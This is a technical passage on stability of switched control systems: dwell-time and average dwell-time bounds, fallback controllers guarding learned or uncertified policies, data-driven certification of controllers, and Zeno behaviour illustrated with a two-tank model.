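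A learned policy without a Lyapunov function does not offer these guarantees. The module could use the fallback's function instead and allow a return only when that function's value is lower than at the last return. The state would then be closer to the target at each return, as measured by that function, but nothing would limit what the policy does afterwards. If the policy takes over with the mass at rest at the target and applies a constant force u = 1 for two seconds, the mass reaches x = 2 and v = 2, and the stiff loop's function rises from 0 to 126. The track is frictionless, and the term -0.1v does not slow the mass here because it is part of the soft and stiff controllers.

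The module must therefore also monitor the function while the policy is active and switch to the fallback when the function reaches a fixed limit. If the module measures the state accurately and reacts quickly enough, the state stays bounded whatever the policy does. The largest allowable limit depends on the states from which the fallback can recover within the machine's physical constraints.

Even so, the mass may never settle at the target. If the policy applies no force to a mass at rest at x = 0.5, the fallback's function stays at 6.25, below a limit of 10, so the fallback never takes over. Gradually lowering the limit to zero would bring the mass to the target, but it would also restrict the policy more and more.

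## Dwell time and average dwell time

The run-time test on stored Lyapunov values requires measuring the state accurately whenever the module considers a switch. A simpler safeguard is to use a clock to delay the next switch. Lin and Antsaklis explain that a stable mode absorbs the energy added by switching if it runs long enough before the next switch.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose each mode i has a Lyapunov function Vᵢ that decays at a rate of at least λ while the mode is active:

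Vᵢ(x(t)) ≤ e^(-λt) Vᵢ(x(0)).

Suppose also that a single number μ ≥ 1 limits the ratio between any two of the functions:

Vⱼ(x) ≤ μVᵢ(x) at every state x.

If mode 1 runs for T seconds, V₁ falls to at most e^(-λT) times its starting value. When mode 2 takes over, the state does not jump, but V₂ replaces V₁ as the active function, and its value can be up to μ times as high. From the start of one mode to the start of the next, the active value therefore changes by a factor of at most μe^(-λT). This factor is below 1 if

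T > ln(μ)/λ.

A dwell time is a minimum time between consecutive switches. If it exceeds ln(μ)/λ, the value of the active mode's Lyapunov function shrinks from each switch to the next, whatever the order of the modes. Such a bound always exists for a finite family of stable linear modes, because every quadratic Lyapunov function lies between two positive multiples of ‖x‖², so μ is finite.

For the spring with friction 0.1, take

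V₁ = x² + 0.1xv + v² and V₂ = 4x² + 0.1xv + v².

Under the soft controller, V₁ changes at the rate -0.1x² - 0.01xv - 0.1v², which equals -0.1V₁. Under the stiff controller, V₂ changes at the rate -0.1V₂, so λ = 0.1. The ratio V₂/V₁ reaches its maximum of 4.01 close to the turning points. With μ = 4.01, the bound is ln(4.01)/0.1, or 13.9 seconds between switches.

Shorten and colleagues give a method for finding λ and μ when no such convenient functions are available. They choose λ₀ > 0 small enough that Aᵢ + λ₀I is still Hurwitz for every mode, then solve the Lyapunov equation with Q = I for each shifted matrix to get Pᵢ. The resulting functions xᵀPᵢx decay at a rate of at least 2λ₀ in the original modes, and μ is the largest eigenvalue of all the Pᵢ divided by the smallest. For the spring, λ₀ = 0.04 gives a bound of 17.3 seconds, and the bound approaches 13.9 seconds as λ₀ approaches 0.05.

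An older bound, due to Morse, uses the trajectories themselves. Each mode must run until it can no longer leave the state farther from the target than when the mode started. The soft controller never leaves the state farther away, so its wait is zero, while the stiff controller's is about 13.5 seconds. Morse's dwell time is the longest of these waits. Shorten and colleagues point out that it can be positive even for modes that share a Lyapunov function and so need no wait.

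### Counting round trips

The difference V₂ - V₁ is 3x², which is never negative, so only a switch from the soft controller to the stiff one can raise the active value. The factor 4.01 therefore applies once per round trip from soft to stiff and back, and 13.9 seconds per round trip is enough, however that time is divided between the two controllers.

Rescaling V₂ to ½V₂ gives the same result. A switch in either direction then multiplies the active value by at most 2.004, and the general formula requires just under 7 seconds between switches.

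The round-trip bound is close to the best possible. The patient rule from the previous section takes 14.9 seconds per round trip and converges. If it runs the stiff controller for one and a half extra oscillations instead of two, a round trip takes 13.3 seconds and multiplies the speed by 1.027, so the swing slowly diverges even though the switches are at least 5.5 seconds apart. The shortest safe dwell time for the spring is between 5.5 and 7 seconds.

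### Average dwell time

A fixed dwell time rules out even a single pair of quick switches, which a long quiet period afterwards could easily make up for. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, replaced it with a limit on the number of switches. A switching signal has average dwell time τₐ if the number N of switches in every time interval of length L satisfies

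N ≤ N₀ + L/τₐ.

The constant N₀, called the chatter bound, allows for bursts of switches. With N₀ = 1, consecutive switches must be at least τₐ apart, so the definition reduces to a fixed dwell time. With N₀ = 5, five switches may follow each other in quick succession.

A counter can enforce the average dwell-time limit. Tanwani (2022), in *Input-to-State Stability of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions*, describes one that holds at most N₀ credits and gains at most one every τₐ seconds. Each switch uses one credit and can occur only if at least one is available. Kundu and Chatterjee (2017), in *Stabilizing switching signals*, warn against treating N₀ as a new allowance for each interval. After a burst of switches uses all the credits, the system can switch at most once every τₐ seconds until a pause in switching lets credits accumulate again.

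Hespanha and Morse's theorem applies to any closed and bounded family of matrices Aₚ for which every Aₚ + λ₀I is Hurwitz. For each decay rate below λ₀, there is a finite τ* such that the switched system is uniformly exponentially stable at that rate whenever the average dwell time is at least τ*, for any fixed N₀.

The inequalities behind the fixed bound also prove this result. After t seconds and N switches, the active value has changed by a factor of at most μᴺe^(-λt). Since N is at most N₀ + t/τₐ, this factor is at most

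μ^(N₀) e^(-(λ - ln(μ)/τₐ)t).

The exponent is negative exactly when τₐ > ln(μ)/λ, the same bound as before. The burst allowance changes only the constant multiplying the exponential. For the spring with the rescaled functions, an average of 10 seconds between switches guarantees a decay rate of about 3% per second in the active value. *Hybrid Control of ADT Switched Linear Systems subject to Actuator Saturation* (2026) builds on this formula to handle motors with limited force.

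The constant N₀ can still matter for safety. An allowance of ten switches is enough for five half cycles of the diverging rule, after which the mass crosses the target 18 times as fast as it did at the start. This takes under 12 seconds. The mass converges afterwards, but it may already have left the track. No single overshoot limit holds for every N₀ unless the system is stable under arbitrary switching, because any finite stretch of any signal satisfies the definition if N₀ is large enough.

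### Different waiting times for different modes

The general bound treats all modes and all switches alike. *Stability of Reset and Impulsive Continuous-time Linear Switched Systems* (2023) defines mode-dependent dwell times, which give each mode j its own minimum running time τⱼ. Kundu and Chatterjee review the corresponding bound. If Vⱼ decays at rate λⱼ, and a switch into mode j multiplies the active value by at most μⱼ, it is enough that

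τⱼ > ln(μⱼ)/λⱼ for every mode j.

Each visit to a mode then offsets the increase at its start. The times may also be averages, with a separate burst allowance for each mode.

For the spring, entering the stiff mode can multiply the active value by 4.01, so each visit must last 13.9 seconds. Entering the soft mode never raises it, so the soft controller may hand over at any moment. Multiplying V₂ by a constant shifts the waiting time from one mode to the other:

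| Function for the stiff mode | Wait in the stiff mode | Wait in the soft mode |
|---|---|---|
| V₂ | 13.9 s | 0 s |
| ½V₂ | 6.95 s | 6.93 s |
| ¼V₂ | 0.02 s | 13.9 s |

The total stays at 13.9 seconds, and the designer can choose how to divide it. Kundu and Chatterjee's framework goes further by giving each ordered pair of modes its own factor μᵢⱼ. This helps when there are many modes and only a few of the possible switches add much energy.

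### Tests that follow the motion

The formula ln(μ)/λ ignores where the state goes during the wait. The worst ratio between two functions may occur at a state that the system cannot reach just when the switch takes place. A test that José Geromel and Patrizio Colaneri published in 2006 takes the motion into account. It looks for positive definite matrices Pᵢ such that

Aᵢ'Pᵢ + PᵢAᵢ is negative definite for every mode i, and

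e^(Aᵢ'T)Pⱼe^(AᵢT) - Pᵢ is negative definite for every pair i ≠ j.

The first condition makes each function Vᵢ decrease while mode i is active. Under the second, after T seconds in mode i, the next mode's function is lower than Vᵢ was at the start of those T seconds. If mode i runs for longer than T, the second condition applies to its last T seconds, and the first ensures that Vᵢ has already decreased before then. The active function therefore starts each mode at a lower value than it started the previous one, even if its value jumps up at the switch.

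For a given T, both conditions are linear matrix inequalities. If one T satisfies them, every longer T does too, so an engineer can approximate the shortest by bisection. For the spring, V₁ and ½V₂ satisfy both conditions at T = 7. After seven seconds under the soft controller, ½V₂ is at most 0.995 times the initial V₁. After seven seconds under the stiff controller, V₁ is at most 0.497 times the initial V₂, just below the limit of 0.5.

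For digital controllers, the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) gives the same test but replaces the exponential with the matrix power Aᵢᵀ, where T is the number of steps.

The test is hard to apply when engineers know a mass or friction coefficient only within a range, because the entries of the matrix exponential depend on these numbers in a complicated way. *Convex conditions for robust stabilization of uncertain switched systems* (2013) gives an equivalent test without the exponential. It uses a function for each mode that changes with the time since the last switch, and the matrices Aᵢ enter the conditions linearly. *Affine characterizations of minimum and mode-dependent dwell-times for uncertain linear switched systems* (2012) allows each mode its own range of running times, and a mode with an upper limit on its running time need not be stable.

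Tests based on quadratic functions can still overestimate the required dwell time. According to Shorten and colleagues, Fabian Wirth proved that conditions of this kind are both necessary and sufficient when general norms replace the quadratic functions. In practice, engineers enlarge the class of functions step by step. *Stability of Switched Linear Systems under Dwell Time Switching* (2014) builds each function from several quadratic pieces and obtains a sequence of upper bounds. Numerical examples suggest that these bounds may converge to the shortest safe dwell time. In discrete time, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems* (2021) applies the inequalities over cycles of L switches. If the minimum and maximum dwell times are fixed in advance, the test is exact when L is large enough.

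### A safe dwell time can fail as an average

These sharper tests apply to fixed dwell times. Engineers often treat fixed and average dwell times as interchangeable, since sufficiently slow switching is safe in both senses. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025), in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, show that the same number of seconds can be safe as a fixed dwell time and unsafe as an average. Their example has the modes

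A₁ = [[-0.1, 1], [-2, -0.1]] and A₂ = [[-0.03, 1], [-1, -0.03]].

A test of the Geromel–Colaneri type proves that a fixed dwell time of 2.1 seconds is safe. Consider a signal that alternates between mode 1 for 1.11 seconds, in which the state makes a quarter turn around the origin, and mode 2 for 4.71 seconds, in which it makes three quarters of a turn. The signal switches twice every 5.82 seconds, so its average dwell time is 2.91 seconds. This is above 2.1, but a state that starts on the first axis ends each period about 10% farther from the origin and therefore diverges. The signal meets the average dwell time condition with a burst allowance of only N₀ = 2.

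The difference follows from two functions of the state variables x and y. In mode 1, 2x² + y² decays at rate 0.2, and in mode 2, x² + y² decays at rate 0.06. Only the switch into mode 1 can raise the value of the active mode's function, by a factor of at most 2. A fixed dwell time keeps the system in mode 1 long enough to benefit from the faster decay, so 2.67 seconds in each mode is enough to offset the factor of 2. An average dwell time lets the system leave mode 1 quickly and spend almost all its time in mode 2. The slower decay there takes up to 11.6 seconds to offset the same factor, or 5.8 seconds for each of the two switches in a cycle.

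Della Rossa and Tanwani reduce this to 5.47 seconds, which is 2.6 times the fixed dwell time that the matrix inequalities certified. They use a numerical method that Hafstein and Tanwani (2023) developed in *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, which searches over functions with polyhedral level sets.

Della Rossa and Tanwani also asked whether the conditions of Hespanha and Morse are necessary. For linear modes, they look for a norm vᵢ for each mode and a number α ≥ 0 such that vᵢ decays at a rate of at least ρ + α in its own mode and

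vᵢ(x) ≤ e^(ατ)vⱼ(x) for all i, j and x.

They proved that such norms exist for some α exactly when there are constants M and α for which every trajectory, under every switching signal, satisfies

‖x(t)‖ ≤ M e^(ατN) e^(-(ρ+α)t) ‖x(0)‖,

where N counts the switches up to time t, including the start. Each switch may then cost a fixed factor, and the passing of time makes up for it. This property implies exponential stability for average dwell time τ with every burst allowance N₀. Whether stability for every N₀ implies the property in turn is a conjecture they leave open. Unlike the tests for a fixed dwell time, these conditions do not require solving the equations of motion, which makes them easier to check for nonlinear modes. Liu, Della Rossa and Tanwani, in *Converse Lyapunov Theorem for Switched Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Switching Signals*, extend the result to families that include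 unstable modes.

### Disturbances and nonlinear modes

A real machine also encounters wind, slopes and sensor noise. Suppose these add at most g per second to each function, so that dV/dt ≤ -λV + g in the active mode. Without switching, the value settles at or below g/λ. With switches at least T seconds apart, the value just after a switch eventually settles at or below

μ(1 - e^(-λT))/(1 - μe^(-λT)) times g/λ.

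This limit is finite whenever T exceeds ln(μ)/λ, but it grows sharply as T approaches that bound. For the spring with the rescaled functions, it is 2.4 times g/λ when switches are 20 seconds apart and about 20 times g/λ when they are 7.5 seconds apart. A dwell time that barely guarantees convergence in still air may therefore be a poor choice in wind. Tanwani presents a theorem by Vu, Chatterjee and Liberzon that extends the guarantee to average dwell times, with the same bound ln(μ)/λ.

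The modes may also have different resting points, for example when the learned policy follows a path and the fallback stops the machine. Each switch then sends the state toward a different resting point, so in general the state cannot settle at one point. *Ultimate Boundedness for Switched Systems with Multiple Equilibria Under Disturbances* (Veer and Poulakakis, 2018) proves that a long enough average dwell time still brings the state into a bounded set, provided that each mode tolerates disturbances by itself. This set grows with the disturbance. *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* (Cinto, Vallarella and colleagues, 2026) gives switching rules that keep the state in a prescribed region around an operating point, which need not be a resting point of any mode.

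For nonlinear modes, there may be no finite μ, and even very slow switching can then fail. Tanwani's counterexample starts from two stable matrices A₁ and A₂ that can diverge under switching, and uses the modes

dx/dt = |Aₚx|Aₚx.

Each mode follows the same paths as its linear counterpart, but it moves more slowly the closer the state is to the origin. Some switching signal keeps the state circulating on a closed loop. If the loop is a tenth of the size, every part of the motion takes ten times as long, so the switches are ten times as far apart in time. For any dwell time, the switching on a small enough loop therefore satisfies it without the state converging. With a similar pair of modes that slow down far from the origin, the state can diverge from distant starting points, however long the dwell time.

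Tanwani's remedy is to limit how long the decay takes to undo a switch. If a switch can raise the active value from s to χ(s), and the value decays at a rate ψ, the recovery takes at most

∫ dr/ψ(r), with r running from s to χ(s).

If this time has a finite upper limit over all s > 0, any average dwell time above the limit makes the system stable. With χ(s) = μs and ψ(r) = λr, the integral is ln(μ)/λ, which is the bound for linear modes.

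### When a timer blocks the fallback

A dwell time applies to every switch, including the one to the fallback. If the learned policy has just taken control and begins to steer towards an accident, the fallback cannot intervene until the dwell time ends. Hespanha and Morse describe a similar danger in adaptive control, where a supervisor tries out several controllers on a poorly known machine. If the supervisor must keep an unsuitable controller for a fixed time, the state of a nonlinear system can grow to infinity before that time is up. The equation dx/dt = x², for instance, takes x from 1 to infinity in one second.

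Even a short timer can block the fallback until recovery is impossible. In the earlier example, the unstable system dx/dt = x + u has a motor limited to forces between -1 and 1, so the fallback can recover only from states between -1 and 1. If the policy applies u = 1 at x = 0.5, the state reaches x = 1 after 0.29 seconds, and a timer that blocks the fallback for longer than this makes recovery impossible. An average dwell time has the same weakness whenever the policy applies a harmful input after a burst of switches has used up the credits.

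The decision module can avoid this by restricting only the return to the policy. Takeovers and returns alternate, so limiting returns also limits the number of takeovers without delaying any of them. If the fallback runs for at least W seconds each time, any interval of length L contains at most 2 + 2L/W switches, which is an average dwell time of W/2 with a burst allowance of 2. For the spring, the fallback must run for at least 13.9 seconds each time (first row of the table of waiting times). This calculation doesn't use the policy's own decay and only requires that V₁ not rise while the policy is active.

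The designer must use a bound for average dwell time here. Suppose the policy in Della Rossa and Tanwani's example is mode 1 and the fallback is mode 2. A designer who doubled the safe fixed dwell time of 2.1 seconds would wait 4.2 seconds before each return to the policy. In their diverging signal, the fallback runs for 4.71 seconds each time, so the signal would meet this requirement and still diverge.

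A timer on the return side can also keep the fallback active longer than necessary, because it must allow for the worst state at takeover. In the spring example, it keeps the fallback active for 13.9 seconds, while the continuous test on stored values returned control before the next turning point. The fallback must be safe to run for the whole wait, so the takeover must occur inside its region of attraction. The calculation also assumes that the policy has a Lyapunov function with a known ratio to the fallback's. If the policy's function can increase while the policy is active, the fallback needs extra time to undo that increase.

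## When the learned policy may itself be unstable

The dwell-time theorems assume that every mode is stable, but few learned policies come with a proof of stability. Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) point out in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* that standard reinforcement learning offers no formal way to establish that a policy brings the system to its goal, so engineers can generally only test it. If the policy is unstable, a dwell time can do harm by keeping the system in the unstable mode for longer.

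Suppose the spring's policy is u = -x + 0.2v, which pushes the mass in the direction it is already moving, and the fallback is still the stiff controller, u = -4x - 0.1v. If the system switches between them every 30 seconds, the swing at least doubles each time both have run, and if it switches every 60 seconds, the swing grows more than ninefold. Lin and Antsaklis name two dangers when one mode is unstable, staying in it too long and switching to it too often, and a dwell time addresses only the second.

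### Limiting the time in unstable modes

Zhai et al. (2001) proved in *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems* that a linear switched system is exponentially stable if its average dwell time is long enough and the ratio of time in stable modes to time in unstable modes never falls below a certain constant.

The proof uses the same inequality as the stable case. Suppose each mode has a function Vᵢ that decays at a rate of at least λₛ if the mode is stable and grows at a rate of at most λᵤ if it is unstable. A switch multiplies the active value by at most μ, as before. After t seconds with N switches, of which U seconds were in unstable modes, the active value has changed by a factor of at most

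μᴺ e^(-λₛ(t - U) + λᵤU).

With U = 0 this is the earlier formula. The new condition limits U in the way that an average dwell time limits N. In every time interval of length L,

U ≤ T₀ + ρL,

where ρ is the permitted share of unstable time and T₀ is a one-time allowance. Inserting both limits gives a factor of at most

μ^(N₀) e^((λₛ + λᵤ)T₀) e^(-(λₛ(1 - ρ) - λᵤρ - ln(μ)/τₐ)t).

The state therefore converges if ρ < λₛ/(λₛ + λᵤ) and

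τₐ > ln(μ)/(λₛ(1 - ρ) - λᵤρ),

which is the form that Kundu and Chatterjee give. Liu and colleagues combine the two requirements into one:

(1 + λᵤ/λₛ)ρ + ln(μ)/(λₛτₐ) < 1.

The first term is the amount of the available decay lost to unstable time, and the second is the amount lost to switching. A designer can allow more of one by reducing the other.

The limit on U has to hold in every interval to give a uniform guarantee. Kundu and Chatterjee also describe conditions that restrict only the long-run frequencies. Under those conditions, the state converges for each permitted switching signal, but no single bound covers all the signals, because the learned policy could run for an hour before the switching settles to its long-run frequencies.

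*A general stability criterion for switched linear systems* (2009) gives an example of a stable system that spends more time in unstable modes than in stable ones. This is possible because stability depends on how fast each mode shrinks or enlarges the state.

### A spring with slightly negative friction

Now let the policy be u = -x + 0.02v, with the same stiff fallback. Under the policy alone, the swing doubles about every 69 seconds. The functions

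V₁ = x² - 0.02xv + v² and V₂ = 4x² + 0.1xv + v²

change at the rates +0.02V₁ under the policy and -0.1V₂ under the fallback. If switching cost nothing, the fallback would need a share s of the time with 0.1s > 0.02(1 - s), which means more than one sixth.

Switching does have a cost. The ratio V₂/V₁ lies between 0.999 and 4.003, so a round trip from policy to fallback and back multiplies the active value by at most 4.01, whose logarithm is 1.39. After p seconds under the policy, the fallback must therefore run for more than

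(1.39 + 0.02p)/0.1 = 13.9 + 0.2p seconds.

| Length of a round trip | Time under the policy | Time under the fallback | Fallback's share | Growth of the swing under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 5.1 s | 14.9 s | 75% | 1.05 |
| 30 s | 13.4 s | 16.6 s | 55% | 1.14 |
| 60 s | 38.4 s | 21.6 s | 36% | 1.47 |
| 120 s | 88.4 s | 31.6 s | 26% | 2.4 |
| 600 s | 488 s | 112 s | 19% | 132 |

Longer round trips bring the required share down towards one sixth. They also leave the policy in control for longer, and after 488 seconds the swing is 132 times as wide. The fallback would eventually undo this growth, but the mass would have left any real track long before then. A designer therefore needs to limit each stay in the policy as well as the overall share. *A Simple Loop Dwell Time Approach for Stability of Switched Systems* (2017) calls the limit on each stay the flee time, and *Stability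 of Bimodal Planar Switched Linear Systems* (2021) calculates the dwell time needed in the stable mode as a function of it, as the formula 13.9 + 0.2p does here.

A decision module can enforce both limits with a single counter, which Liu and colleagues call a hybrid timer. For the spring, the counter rises by 6.94 at every switch and by 0.2 per second under the policy. It falls by 1 per second under the fallback until it reaches zero. If the module allows a maximum of 20 and returns control to the policy only when the counter is at zero, the policy can run for about 30 seconds, and the fallback then needs 20 seconds to clear the counter. A real design would add a small margin to these rates. Liu and colleagues also prove that, conversely, Lyapunov functions with matching rates and jumps exist if the state always obeys an exponentially decaying bound that only the counter's value can loosen.

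### Bounding the growth rate of a neural network

These calculations require a function V₁ and an upper bound on its growth rate λᵤ under the policy. Overestimating λᵤ is safe but makes the fallback run longer than necessary.

A neural network usually has no V₁, but the module can use the fallback's function V₂ in both modes. The active value then never jumps, so μ = 1, but the growth rate is higher. Under u = -x + 0.02v, V₂ can grow at 1.52 per second, because the policy's level curves are nearly circular and cut across the tall ellipses of V₂. Each second under the policy then requires 15.2 seconds under the fallback. This wait is still shorter than 13.9 + 0.2p seconds when the stay under the policy lasts less than 0.9 seconds.

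To bound the growth rate without a formula for the policy, write its force as the fallback's force plus a difference e. Then

dV₂/dt = -0.1V₂ + (0.1x + 2v)e,

and |0.1x + 2v| is never more than 2√V₂. If |e| ≤ k√V₂ at every state, V₂ grows at a rate of at most 2k - 0.1. If k is below 0.05, V₂ falls under the policy too, and any switching is safe. For u = -x + 0.02v, the difference is e = 3x + 0.12v, which gives k = 1.50 and a growth rate of at most 2.90.

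| What the designer knows about the policy | Bound on the growth rate | Fallback time after 10 s of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Its formula and its own function V₁ | 0.02 per second | 15.9 s |
| Its exact effect on V₂ | 1.52 per second | 152 s |
| Only how far its force can differ from the fallback's | 2.90 per second | 290 s |

All three rows describe the same policy.

*Analysis of Time-Controlled Switched Systems by Stability Preserving Mappings* (Zhai, Hu and colleagues, 2002) uses a still simpler bound. If the norm of a mode's matrix is at most α, the distance from the target grows no faster than e^(αt). For the same policy, α is 1.01, but the swing's actual growth rate is 0.01. The two differ because the norm measures how fast the state moves in any direction, and here the state mostly moves around the target and hardly away from it.

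For a network, the matrix norm can be replaced by a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that moving the state by some distance changes the network's output by at most L times that distance. If the network alternates matrix multiplications with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, L is at most the product of the matrices' norms. This product is often far too large. Four layers of norm 3 give L = 81, so k could be as high as 85, and the fallback would have to run for about 1,700 seconds after each second of policy. Training the network to keep these norms small would tighten the bound, as would checking the inequality for e directly, region by region.

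As with a common Lyapunov function, no value of k works if the network applies any force to a mass at rest at the target. Adding a constant to the bound on |e| again proves only that the mass comes back near the target.

### Guarding an uncertified linear controller

A module can also switch in response to the state instead of deciding in advance how long each controller runs. *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching* (Lu and Mo, 2022) studies a linear system with random noise at every step. The system normally uses a controller u = K₁x learned from noisy data. When the state's distance from the target reaches a threshold M, a fallback u = K₀x takes over for t steps.

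Lu and Mo prove that the long-run average cost, a weighted sum of squared states and inputs, stays finite even if K₁ is destabilizing. Their bound includes the largest factor by which either controller can enlarge the state in one step, because a state just inside the threshold can jump well beyond it before the fallback takes over.

A small simulated system shows the effect of the waiting time t. The learned controller alone made the state explode. With t = 1, the state oscillated around the threshold because the module returned control as soon as the state was back below it. With t = 30, the module had to take over only once, and the state settled while the learning algorithm improved its controller.

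A second version, *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (Lu and Mo, 2022), switches to the fallback when the two controllers' inputs differ by M or more. While the learned controller is running, it therefore acts like the fallback with a limited disturbance, and the cost bound no longer depends on K₁.

The guaranteed bound on the cost grows with M², but if K₁ is stabilizing, a low threshold M triggers needless takeovers. With Gaussian noise, the extra cost of these takeovers shrinks faster than exponentially as M increases. The proof of this result requires t to be large enough for one quadratic Lyapunov function to decrease both in a single step under K₁ and over t consecutive steps under K₀. The bound for a destabilizing K₁ holds for any t.

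Malaniya and colleagues extend the idea to neural networks with a method called CALF-Wrapper. Reinforcement learning often trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the policy's future reward. At each step, CALF-Wrapper uses the critic's estimate and a random number to choose between the policy and the fallback. Under the stated assumptions, the combined controller has the fallback's ability to reach the goal and stay there. The method runs without a model of the machine, but it does not detect or prevent constraint violations on the way to the goal.

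### Certifying a controller before using it

A more cautious design keeps the learned controller out of use until the data show that it is stable. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Abbaszadeh Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) develops this approach for linear systems whose matrices are unknown. Each mode is a different system to control, rather than a different controller for the same system. One proposed application is medical treatment, where each drug makes the patient's body respond differently and the physician picks the next drug only after seeing the response to the current one. Similarly, the algorithm learns which mode comes next only after entering the current one, and then decides how to control the current mode and when to leave it.

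The safety requirement limits growth from one switch to the next. The expected squared distance from the target at a switch may be at most ᾱ times its value at the previous switch, plus a term for noise. The user chooses ᾱ between 0 and 1. If the matrices were known, a sufficient dwell time would be

τ = ln(r₁r₂/ᾱ)/(-ln(1 - η)) steps, and at least one.

Each mode has a quadratic Lyapunov function x'Px. r₁ and r₂ are the ratios of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of P in the current and next modes, and η is the guaranteed fractional decrease per step in the current mode. With r₁ = 4, r₂ = 3, η = 0.1 and ᾱ = 0.5, the system must stay in the current mode for at least 31 steps. This minimum is the usual dwell-time bound ln(μ)/λ plus an allowance for the required shrinkage ᾱ.

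Since the matrices are unknown, the algorithm estimates them by least squares and calculates a region around the estimate that contains the true values with high probability. It then uses convex optimization over this region to find a controller and a matrix to use in place of P in the dwell-time formula. The algorithm fixes the controller when the system enters a mode and updates its estimates only after the system leaves that mode. It also adds a little random noise to the input, including while the fallback runs, so that it can learn how the system responds.

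Before each stay in mode i, a test decides which controller to use. The learned controller passes if

(nᵢ + cᵢ)^(1/2 - ζ) ≥ ln(2dt/δ).

Here nᵢ is the number of steps spent in the mode so far, cᵢ is a constant, d is the number of state variables, t is the current time and δ is a chosen error probability. The exponent ζ, between 0 and ½, sets how quickly the added noise fades. A controller that passes is stabilizing with probability at least 1 - 3δ. Until a controller passes, the algorithm uses a fallback already known to stabilize that mode. The test checks only whether there are enough data to trust the optimization, and does not examine the controller itself.

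The best choice for the total cost is ζ = ¼. The number of steps the fallback runs in each mode then grows slowly, at most like the fourth power of a logarithm, but it can still be large. With two state variables, δ = 0.01 and t = 10,000, the test requires nᵢ + cᵢ to reach about 53,000. Making the run a thousand times as long raises this threshold only about 4.5-fold.

The constant cᵢ gives the count a head start, and under the algorithm's assumptions it depends on how well the designer knows the system beforehand. With one input, a head start of 53,000 would require an initial estimate of the matrices with a total error (the square root of the sum of the entries' squared errors) of at most 0.13.

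The estimated dwell times can be longer than the ideal ones, and the excess shrinks as data accumulate. Abbaszadeh Chekan and colleagues measure the overall price of learning as regret, the extra cost compared with a benchmark that knows every mode's matrices. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected regret grows at most like

m^(1/4) n^(3/4) + b,

where m is the number of modes, n is the number of switches and b counts the switches into a mode that is not uniformly cheaper to control than the current one. If such switches are rare, the regret per switch tends to zero, halving each time n grows sixteenfold. If they make up a fixed share of all switches, the bound does not guarantee this.

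The guarantee also requires the designer to supply, in advance, a stabilizing fallback for every mode, a good initial estimate, and bounds on the size of the unknown matrices and on the optimal cost. These are not enough to calculate the dwell time under the fallback, because the algorithm does so by solving a Lyapunov equation that contains the true matrices, which are unknown. A designer would have to replace the solution with a bound established beforehand.

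The test can rely on counting data because a linear system has a fixed number of unknown entries, and the random inputs eventually reveal all of them. A nonlinear system can behave differently in regions the data never reached, so the same count would not be enough to certify a neural network.

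## Zeno behavior, chattering and hysteresis

The guarantees so far assume that the system switches only finitely many times in any bounded period. A rule that switches by a clock meets this condition, but one that switches when the state crosses a boundary may not. In that case, the guarantees do not apply until the designer changes the rule or proves that the switches stay separated in time.

Zeno behavior means infinitely many switches in a finite time. A bouncing ball is the standard example. If a ball leaves the ground at 10 metres per second, gravity is 10 m/s² and each bounce halves the speed, its flights last 2 seconds, 1 second, half a second and so on. The model therefore produces infinitely many bounces in 4 seconds.

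Chattering is very fast switching back and forth across a boundary. In an idealized model, it begins the moment the state reaches the boundary, with no time between switches. In a real controller, the sampling period limits the switching rate. But the time between the ball's bounces is always positive, although it shrinks toward zero. *Dynamics and Optimal Control of State-Triggered Affine Hybrid Systems* (Clark, 2024) uses "Zeno" only for behavior like the ball's and calls infinitely many switches at a single instant "blocking".

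### Two tanks and one hose

Two tanks leak at constant rates v₁ and v₂, and a single hose delivers water at rate w. A controller has to keep each tank above a minimum volume, so it moves the hose to a tank as soon as that tank falls to its minimum. Johansson, Lygeros and Sastry, in *Modeling of Hybrid Systems*, assume that w is larger than either leak rate but smaller than v₁ + v₂, so the hose can refill either tank but cannot keep up with both.

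Call the water above a tank's minimum its spare water. Suppose the hose has just moved to tank 2, and tank 1 has e litres to spare. Tank 1 uses these up in e/v₁ minutes, while tank 2 gains (w - v₂)e/v₁ litres. The hose then returns to tank 1 and stays until tank 2 has lost its gain, which takes (w - v₂)e/(v₁v₂) minutes. Tank 1 gains w - v₁ litres per minute during that time, so one full round multiplies its spare water by

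(w - v₁)(w - v₂)/(v₁v₂).

This factor is below 1 exactly when w < v₁ + v₂. Each round is then shorter than the last by the same factor, so the durations form a geometric series with a finite sum.

Karl Henrik Johansson, in *Zeno Hybrid Automata*, uses leaks of 2 and 3, an inflow of 4, minimum volumes of 1 and starting volumes of 2. In litres and minutes, with the hose in tank 1 at the start, the first six intervals are:

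| Hose fills | Duration | Time at the end | Spare water in tank 1 | Spare water in tank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tank 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.667 | 0 |
| tank 2 | 0.833 | 1.167 | 0 | 0.833 |
| tank 1 | 0.278 | 1.444 | 0.556 | 0 |
| tank 2 | 0.278 | 1.722 | 0 | 0.278 |
| tank 1 | 0.093 | 1.815 | 0.185 | 0 |
| tank 2 | 0.093 | 1.907 | 0 | 0.093 |

After the first interval of 1/3 minute, the first round lasts 10/9 minutes and each later round lasts a third as long as the one before. The total is 1/3 + (10/9)/(1 - 1/3) = 2 minutes. This total can also be found without summing the series, because the two tanks together lose v₁ + v₂ - w litres per minute wherever the hose is. Here they lose 1 litre per minute and start with 2 litres to spare, so the spare water runs out after 2 minutes.

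### How Zeno models mislead

In this model, neither tank ever falls below its minimum, because the model's time never passes two minutes. Anyone who checked only the volumes would therefore conclude that the controller is safe, although the real tanks keep losing water and at least one eventually runs dry. A sound proof must also show that the model's time can continue indefinitely.

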